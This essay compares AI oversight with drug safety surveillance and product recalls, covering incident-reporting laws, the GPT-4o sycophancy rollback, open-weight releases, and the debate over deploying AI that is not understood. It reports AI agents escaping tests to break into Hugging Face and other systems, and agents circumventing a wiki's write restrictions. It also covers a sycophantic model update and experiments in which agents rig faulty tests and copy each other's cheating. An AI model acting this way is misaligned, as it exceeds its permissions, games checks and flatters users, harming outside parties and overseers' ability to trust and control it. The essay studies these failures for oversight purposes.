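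Individual reports were unlikely to reveal this. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one of these events about every three years if they all took rofecoxib, and about every six years if none did. Nobody could notice that difference in one practice, and a doctor has no particular reason to blame a painkiller for a 65-year-old man's heart attack. Over a million patient-years, however, the difference amounts to about 7,200 extra events.

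Large databases could reveal the heart risk of the painkiller rofecoxib. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues studied 1.4 million people in a Californian health plan who had taken rofecoxib or similar painkillers. In 2005 they reported that the odds of serious heart disease were 59 per cent higher on rofecoxib than on celecoxib, a similar drug. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States. This estimate is rough because it applies risks measured in trials to the number of prescriptions.

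Merck and the FDA might have known sooner. Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in 2004 and calculated that by the end of 2000 the evidence already showed about 2.3 times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on the comparison treatments. Nearly half of the heart attacks they counted came from VIGOR, so Merck could have made the same argument about naproxen. Even so, nobody started a trial designed to resolve the doubt, although heart attacks are common and serious enough that a doubtful signal was a good reason to start one.

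### What AI developers must report

AI laws now include a form of incident reporting that differs from the Yellow Card scheme in an important way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

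The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. Its definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm may be indirect. New York's deadline and starting date in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

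| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the riskiest general-purpose models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for several other serious harms |

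A short deadline does little good if few events have to be reported. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. AEI, a think tank, concludes that none of the three state laws would have required one. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, because the fourth category might apply, but that uncertainty supports their main objection. A developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated. The duty to report therefore depends on the results of an investigation that might not start without the report, whereas a doctor can file a Yellow Card on suspicion alone.

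One proposal would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would bring in many trivial reports, as schemes for reporting drug side effects do. But regulators need many reports to find patterns, and if the law requires reports only after injuries, most will describe disasters the government already knows about from the news.

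### How many reports there have been

Nobody outside the California government can say how many reports it has received. Members of the public can send reports to the Office of Emergency Services but cannot obtain companies' reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with redactions. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's listing for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows nothing filed yet. At a hearing in August, the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. New York's law cannot have produced any reports yet.

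At least two AI incident reports in Europe are publicly known, both from OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that the company told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki. By contrast, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Two reports are too few to calculate disproportionality.

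California may widen its rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*), and in November the governor's office published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting. Neither step has changed the law so far.

### The German wiki

In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents began passing messages to one another on a little-used German wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that they had permission to read the site but not to write on it, and that they got around its restrictions to post about 18,000 messages. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, a day after a press report about it and at least 97 days after it began.

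It is hard to tell how much of that delay came from slow detection and how much from OpenAI's silence. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the activity, and that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before the company said anything. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report but will not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

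The incident also shows that the idea of an adverse event fits AI awkwardly. A drug reaction happens to a patient, whereas here nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Still, the agents did something their developer neither intended nor prevented, and an early warning system should collect such events. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets no deadline for such an event. The AI Act's duties also begin only when a company puts a model on the market, so a developer might argue that they do not cover a model it uses only internally.

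### What logs can and cannot reveal

AI developers that run models on their own servers can record every interaction and search the records later. A drug company that learns of a new side effect has no comparable record of what happened inside earlier patients. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own past test runs. By 30 July, according to Faegre Drinker, it had found and reported the first break-ins by its own models, at three organisations.

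However, logs are only useful if someone searches them for the right thing. Anthropic apparently did not know about these break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. OpenAI also had signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack, and it conceded in a report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

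Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation. If a chatbot persuades someone to ignore chest pain and they have a heart attack, the developer's logs will contain the advice, but only the hospital's records will contain the heart attack. Sentinel works because an insurer's records contain both the prescription and the later diagnosis. An equivalent for AI would have to connect people's conversations with their medical, financial or school records. That would put their privacy at risk, because many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. The developer would also have to keep the conversations for years, and a thief or a court could obtain them.

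A partial solution would be to borrow Sentinel's design. A developer and a group of hospitals could keep their own records, match them using a code that hides each person's name, and release only totals. Suppose that 1 per cent of people normally go to hospital late with some illness and that relying on a chatbot raises this to 1.1 per cent. Researchers would need about 160,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a popular chatbot has far more users than that. If the developer also released a new version to randomly chosen users first, the comparison would be more convincing than those Sentinel can make with prescriptions. It would show only whether the new version was better or worse than the old one.

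Researchers may not be able to trace a harm to one model. A student may use three chatbots in a week, and each may change versions in that time. A doctor reporting a suspected drug reaction can name the drug and often the batch, but a person harmed by an AI agent's work may not know that an agent was involved. If a model's weights are open, there may also be no central logs to check. Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider establishes a causal link or finds one reasonably likely (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A provider that has trouble establishing the cause may therefore report late without breaking the rule.

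### Harms that no user would report

People harmed by rofecoxib knew they were ill, but if people gradually lose a skill because AI does the work for them, they may never notice and may well be pleased with the product.

Budzyń and colleagues found a possible case in 2025, when they studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that the doctors carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. If the drop was real, about 6 patients in every 100 went home believing that they had no growths when a doctor would previously have found one. Neither these patients nor their doctors had any reason to complain, because they didn't know that anything had been missed.

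The study was not randomised, and other things may have changed at the centres, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor did, but it suggests how to look for this kind of harm. The centres could measure the loss only because they already recorded how often doctors found growths and because some examinations still took place without AI. A law firm or software company that gives every task to an AI agent has no such comparison. It would have to set aside some work for people to do unaided, score the results, and repeat this every few months. It would also have to start before staff came to depend on the agent, so that it had a record of their earlier performance.

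Loss of judgement is even harder to measure, because there is often no agreed way to score it. If millions of people ask the same few models for advice about politics, money or their marriages, their opinions may become more alike or less carefully considered, even if each person is satisfied with every answer. Surveys that follow the same people for years might detect such a change, but opinions change for many other reasons, so it would be hard to tell whether AI was the cause. The same kind of problem delayed the discovery about rofecoxib. The surveys would also need a comparison group of people who do not use AI, and such people are becoming harder to find.

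## Recalls and withdrawals

Discovering a harm protects people only if someone acts on it. If a warning on the label is not enough, the maker or a regulator may have to take the product back. In a recall, the maker collects, repairs or replaces units that people already have. In a market withdrawal, the maker or a regulator ends the supply, as Merck did with rofecoxib. In a rollback, a software company restores an earlier version of its product.

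A recall works only if the maker can find the units and their owners respond. Owners have less to do in a withdrawal if they soon use the product up, as they do with a packet of pills. Both are hard to carry out without a substitute, and a rollback has one only if the company has kept a safer older version. All of these measures depend on the harm stopping when people stop using the product. These safeguards are attractive for AI because a company can take back a product without understanding why it fails, but designing a safe replacement may require that understanding.

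### How long harmful medicines stayed on sale

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that makers or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the harmful reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and three years for medicines launched after 1960. Better surveillance brought reports of harm sooner for newer medicines, but earlier reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals once the harm was known.

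A long delay may reflect weak evidence rather than careless regulators. In 71 per cent of cases the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, and a regulator who acted on every first report would remove many useful drugs. The study covers only medicines that were later withdrawn, so it cannot show how many early alarms were false or how many harmful drugs are still on sale.

Only 43 of the 462 medicines (9.3 per cent) came off the market worldwide, and 179 (39 per cent) did so in just one country. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a company may never have sold a drug in the other countries. But Onakpoya and colleagues found significantly fewer withdrawals per country in Africa than on other continents, and conclude that harmful drugs probably stay on sale longer there. Some countries have drugs withdrawn elsewhere on their essential medicines lists, as the title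 of *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* indicates.

### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that used ammonium nitrate to produce gas in a crash. In many of them, heat and moisture slowly damaged the propellant until it could burst the metal casing and spray fragments into the car. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) counts at least 28 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States since 2009. Carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide.

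The American repair rates below come from *Takata Recall Update*, Insurance Journal's *Only a Third of U.S. Vehicles with Defective Takata Air Bags Repaired* (2017) and *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018), NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) and Consumer Reports' *Takata Airbag Recall*. NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.

| Date | Inflators under recall (millions) | Share repaired or accounted for |
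|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 | 22.5% |
| September 2017 | 43 | 42% |
| December 2018 | 50 | 67% |
| January 2021 | 67 | 75% |
| 2026 | 67 | 91% |

Some of the recent progress is due to owners scrapping their cars, but the result is still unusually good. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8 per cent for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. Owners of cars up to three years old complete about 87 per cent of repairs, but the rate falls as cars age and change hands. Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2020) reports that recalls of older vehicles typically stall at about 60 per cent.

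Once the carmakers had repaired 60 per cent of the cars, the official registration details were wrong for about half of those that remained. They got past that point by buying other records, telephoning owners and visiting homes. When state motor vehicle departments sent letters under their own name, the number of additional repairs more than tripled on average.

Honda tried more than 100 times over almost ten years to reach the owners of a 2002 Accord, but in January 2021 the car's airbag killed a driver who was not the registered owner. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to send more notices, but it cannot make owners bring their cars in.

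Substitutes were also scarce. In October 2015, some replacement kits contained the same type of inflator as the faulty ones they replaced. Officials told owners to accept them and come back later for a permanent repair, because a new inflator had not yet absorbed moisture. NHTSA had not yet decided which of Takata's inflators, if any, would stay safe for the life of a car. In 2021 Ford had to recall more than 154,000 vehicles because dealers might have fitted obsolete Takata inflators during repairs.

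In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled 1.6 million vehicles before anyone was hurt. The inflators in these vehicles contain a drying agent that the deadly ones lacked. None had ruptured, but tests and long-term monitoring had shown that the propellant might be deteriorating. The carmakers could act early because the damage was gradual and they were looking for it.

### Harm that outlasts the supply

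Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, but its inflators stayed in cars. Confirmed American deaths rose from 18 at the beginning of 2021 to at least 28 by November 2026. The inflators become more dangerous with age, so a repair rate of 91 per cent means that less than 91 per cent of the original danger has gone. If, hypothetically, each remaining inflator were five times as likely to rupture as when the recall began, the 9 per cent left would carry 45 per cent of the original danger.

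Recalling a medical implant is harder still. When DePuy recalled the ASR hip in 2010, surgeons stopped fitting it, but thousands of patients already had one. The metal could go on damaging their tissue, and removing the implant required another major operation. Exposure to the hormone diethylstilbestrol could not be reversed at all, and it caused cancer years later in some daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy.

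### Five days in April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. To reduce it, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

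No carmaker could match that. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it did not have to find any units or persuade any owners to return them, and it had an earlier version ready to use instead. It also did not need to know exactly which part of the training had caused the problem. It initially thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause it.

But OpenAI still had to notice the fault, which its tests before release had missed because none of them specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the doubts of expert testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off. Approval is a poor measure here because people may enjoy flattery that is bad for them. This case was blatant enough to show up within days. If a model became slightly more flattering with each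 version, users might not complain for months, and by then every version the company could easily restore might have the same fault.

The rollback also could not reverse what people had already done. If one in a million of those 500 million users had made a serious and permanent mistake with the model's encouragement, such as abandoning a treatment or ending a marriage, that would be 500 people. Nobody knows the real number, and OpenAI could not easily find it from its logs.

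### Being able to switch it off and being able to do without it

A technology is technically reversible if someone can switch it off or restore what came before it, and socially reversible if people and institutions can still manage without it. The April update to GPT-4o was both, partly because nobody had had time to depend on it. GPT-4o itself was less socially reversible because people had come to depend on it.

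When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the fifteen-month-old GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the removal within 24 hours after an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers. Some wanted more time to move their work to another model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people were more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. Altman also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users relied on for their work.

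OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In announcing the decision, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. If that share applied to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025, it would be half a million people. Days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

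The second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded partly because OpenAI had a better substitute. It had responded to complaints by giving newer models more personality and letting users adjust their warmth. In August 2025, the company was not responding to an emergency, and it might have resisted the pressure if GPT-4o had been causing obvious injuries. Still, a developer that gives way within a day over a product it considers outdated may hesitate to withdraw a popular one on uncertain evidence. Collingridge expected a technology to become entrenched over decades, as the car did, but GPT-4o did so in little more than a year.

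Organisations' dependence on models is less emotional. A company may have written its instructions, checks and staff training around how one model behaves. OpenAI therefore lets business and education customers keep using some retired models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Continued access makes an ordinary retirement less disruptive, but it would be dangerous if OpenAI were withdrawing the model because it was unsafe.

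A replacement model does not help if people have lost the ability to work without any model. A possible example from 2025 is the Polish doctors who found fewer precancerous growths when working unaided after their centres introduced AI. If those centres switched the AI off, their patients might get worse examinations than before it was introduced, at least until the doctors regained their skill. To look for such dependence, an organisation can treat an accidental outage as a small trial withdrawal and record which work stopped, which slowed, and which nobody on the staff still knew how to do.

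### Copies that nobody can call back

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it controlled every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Anyone can now download them from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains that once a model's files have spread widely, its developer is less able to restrict who uses them, monitor their use or improve the safeguards.

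Recalling an AI model that people have downloaded would be harder than recalling Takata's airbag inflators. Carmakers could start from registration records, and the number of faulty inflators could not grow once production had stopped. Anyone with a surviving copy of a model's files can make more, and people who want the model for an attack are the most likely to ignore a request to delete it. Most users may eventually switch to a better model, but those who value the old one's faults will not.

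The developer's last good chance to prevent harm therefore comes before release, when it can still hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Moonshot chose to weaken its model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

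| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Similar version trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still solved about 2.4 times as many as its predecessor. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on practical tasks. A model that gets better at understanding and repairing code will probably also get better at breaking it. Users can also retrain their own copies, so someone with suitable data could restore some of what Moonshot left out.

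Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability, not to make the model harmless. It argues that open models help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. This is reasonable, because the same skill serves both attack and defence, and many old systems get little attention. But nobody can reverse the release if attackers turn out to benefit more. The UK's AISI, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, describes the risk of misuse from increasingly capable open models as "persistent and irreversible".

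A hospital or company that has downloaded a model with open weights can keep running it whatever the developer decides, so a sudden retirement cannot disrupt its work as it did for GPT-4o's users. A developer cannot offer this protection and keep the ability to recall the model, because users hold their own copies.

### What remains after a rollback

Even a developer that controls every copy of a model cannot undo the model's past actions by withdrawing it. Restoring last week's version does not recover a file if an agent deleted the only copy, retract a confidential document it sent to a stranger, or return the money if it helped a thief empty a bank account. If the model has revealed a security weakness to an attacker, the attacker will still know about it after the rollback, so the owner of the vulnerable system has to repair it.

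A model's abilities can also survive in other models. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to improve Kimi K3. If the accusation is correct, some of Fable's abilities would remain in K3, whose weights are public, even if Anthropic shut Fable down.

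Code may be the most common thing a withdrawn model leaves behind. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has for months been writing a subtle security flaw into customers' programs. The developer can roll the model back in a day, but the flawed code will keep running in thousands of products. Removing it would require a traditional recall. Someone would have to find every affected program, persuade its owner to act and supply a repair that works. Customers could prepare by recording which model and version wrote each piece of code. Without such records, they would be worse off than the carmakers, who knew which cars they had fitted with Takata's inflators.

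## Does the record justify deploying AI that is not understood?

Boiler tests, dose adjustment and recalls all have some success to their credit, and people who favour releasing AI systems that nobody understands can cite that record. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some technologies became reliable although nobody had mechanistic understanding of them.
2. Empirical safeguards were the reason.
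3. Those safeguards need certain conditions, such as errors small enough to survive and harms that people notice quickly.
4. AI meets those conditions, or people can make it meet them.

If all four premises are true, it is reasonable to deploy AI before understanding it, as long as the safeguards are in place. Lithium and general anaesthesia are enough to establish the first premise, and the failures of particular safeguards support the third. The second and fourth are more doubtful.

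### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made a medical version of this argument in 2019. Some critics wanted doctors to avoid "black box" programs, whose reasoning nobody can follow, even if simpler programs were less accurate. London replied that doctors had prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation. A less accurate program misses more disease, which harms patients.

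Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop the disease, and more likely to die, than those in the comparison group.

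Critics often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the prediction to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a simpler, less accurate model that they could correct. London replies that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, which nobody had tested it on.

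This answer is persuasive, but it narrows his argument. London wants regulators to restrict each program to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. A program that reads mammograms can meet that requirement, but a general-purpose agent cannot, because its users choose the tasks after its release. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

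A 2026 essay on the blog Crooked Timber recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity" for processes whose steps nobody can check in time to be useful. Physicists also relied on some opaque simulations, which estimate a result from many random samples. But they had written the rules those simulations followed, whereas nobody writes the rules inside a trained AI model.

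### Whether the safeguards deserve the credit

A history of reliable technologies suffers from survivorship bias because it leaves out technologies that people tried and abandoned. Suppose people tried 200 technologies that they did not understand, and 20 became reliable. A book about those 20 would describe only successes, although the success rate was 10 per cent. The argument for deploying AI depends on the share of poorly understood technologies that became reliable, which cannot be calculated from the successes alone.

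Medicine is one of the few fields that count their failures. Only about 6 in 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. This is partly a success for empirical safeguards, since trials stop many useless or harmful drugs. But it also means that lithium and aspirin are unusual, and that a safeguard may have to reject most candidates to make the rest reliable. AI developers rarely cancel a finished model, though OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike chemists with a faulty molecule, however, they can retrain a faulty model instead of rejecting it.

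Survivorship bias cannot easily explain why the recorded rates of steamboat explosions and anaesthetic deaths fell, because those rates include the failures. The choice of which technologies to study is still biased, though, because people had no reason to keep decades of records about a technology they had given up.

A falling rate also does not show what caused the fall. The strongest evidence comes from comparisons, and it is mixed. It favours the 1852 steamboat law and monitoring infliximab levels in established patients, but does not show that pulse oximetry improves surgical outcomes. The second premise is therefore true of some safeguards and unproven for others.

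Growing scientific understanding may also have helped make these technologies reliable. It cannot be the whole explanation, because lithium became much safer while its mechanism remained unknown. But doctors measured lithium in the blood with flame photometers, which physicists understood. AI developers often use one model to monitor another, so nobody fully understands the monitoring model either.

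Luck is hardest to rule out for the largest dangers. Morone and Woodhouse examined five areas of risk, from toxic chemicals to the greenhouse effect. Suppose, generously, that all five have escaped catastrophe for good, and that each had the same independent probability p of ending in one. The chance of five good outcomes is

(1 − p)⁵,

which is still 5 per cent when p is 0.45. Five successes are therefore compatible with almost even odds of disaster each time.

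### Intellectual debt

The fourth premise, that AI can meet the conditions, faces a problem that testing one product at a time does not reveal. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls it intellectual debt, which people take on when they use an answer that works and put off finding out why, sometimes indefinitely. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) accepts some of this debt, remarking that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries about what happens when the debts accumulate.

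Without a theory, it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual inputs. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image-recognition system identified it as guacamole. The system did very well on ordinary photographs, but that did not protect it against someone deliberately looking for an image it would get wrong.

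The risks of using unexplained systems also compound when those systems interact. Two drugs that are each safe alone may be dangerous together, and doctors often learn this only after both are on the market. Zittrain expects machine learning to spread this problem to many other fields, because one system's output will become another's input.

Even very simple programs can interact badly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking more than $1.7 million for an ordinary used book about flies. One seller's price was always 0.9983 times the other's, and the second seller's was 1.27059 times the first's. Each full round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by

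0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At one round a day, the price of a $100 book would pass $1.7 million in about 41 days. Each rule made commercial sense alone, and testing either program by itself would have revealed no problem.

Testing every combination of systems quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Ten systems can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. Most of these groups will never interact, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter. There may also be nobody responsible for checking, since intellectual debt can build up between systems with different owners. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" of where people rely on unexplained answers, and would give academics access to widely used algorithms and data. This would help researchers decide what to study first, but it would not show them what happens when two listed systems interact.

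### Faults that copies share

A general-purpose model can also bring the same fault into many fields at once. All copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different programs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. On average, about ten hospitals will have a failure each day, and neighbouring hospitals can help them. If all 1,000 use one model that fails everywhere on one day in a hundred, the average number of failures is the same, but on that day no hospital has a working program.

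Drugs share faults in this way too, because every tablet contains the same molecule. But one patient's bad reaction does not make the next patient ill, so doctors can learn from the first cases. A fault in one AI agent may spread to others that read its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested whether cheating spreads from agent to agent, using 20,111 agents based on six frontier models.

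Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code, which was usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

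The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

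If four agents cheated independently at the 7 per cent rate, all four would cheat about once in 42,000 tasks. If the first cheated at that rate, had its work accepted, and each of the others then copied it 94 per cent of the time, all four would cheat about once in 17 tasks.

Agents began cheating without having seen a cheat. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read the sentence, 4 cheated.

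In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. The share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent. Warnings helped much less once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate experiment with teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

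The experiments with labels are the strongest evidence, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label in the record. It is less certain how far the results apply elsewhere, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit also did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one, but in the networks none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

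Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A team of different models might therefore resist contagion better, but the experiments did not test this because each network contained copies of only one model. The results do show that a developer who tests agents one at a time may greatly underestimate how often a team will break a rule.

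### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work on the limits of AI, think people will usually have time to deal with such problems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when AI methods improve quickly. Electric power took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, since owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

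They also expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not be put in charge of a factory. Many of the protections they favour are outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can block the fraud, and people can build the filter without understanding the model.

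Kapoor and Narayanan have since stated the limits of this argument more precisely. In May 2026, they stressed in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so protection against misuse depends on how well society strengthens its defences. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. In a post that September, Narayanan wrote that human control could break down at the point where this loop is fully automated, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power.

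The weakest part of the case is its assumption that risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so slow adoption by customers could not have protected the victims.

### Learning through repeated deployment

OpenAI's case for releasing models one after another depends on progress being continuous. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected a sudden jump to systems that could change the world, so it treated early models with great caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Each release also gives society time to adapt.

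The strongest evidence for this view is that deployment exposes faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is the kind of trial and error that Wildavsky advocated. It worked because few people had access and OpenAI could stop the model.

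*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that important changes between models may make earlier precautions useless. It also argues that people who wait for visible harm from a rapidly growing technology will respond too late. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

OpenAI also accepts that repeated deployment has a limit. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than people, without being able to align and control them robustly. In 2026 OpenAI called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI does not explain in either statement how a company would recognise, before releasing a system, that it had reached the limit.

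### Waiting for interpretability

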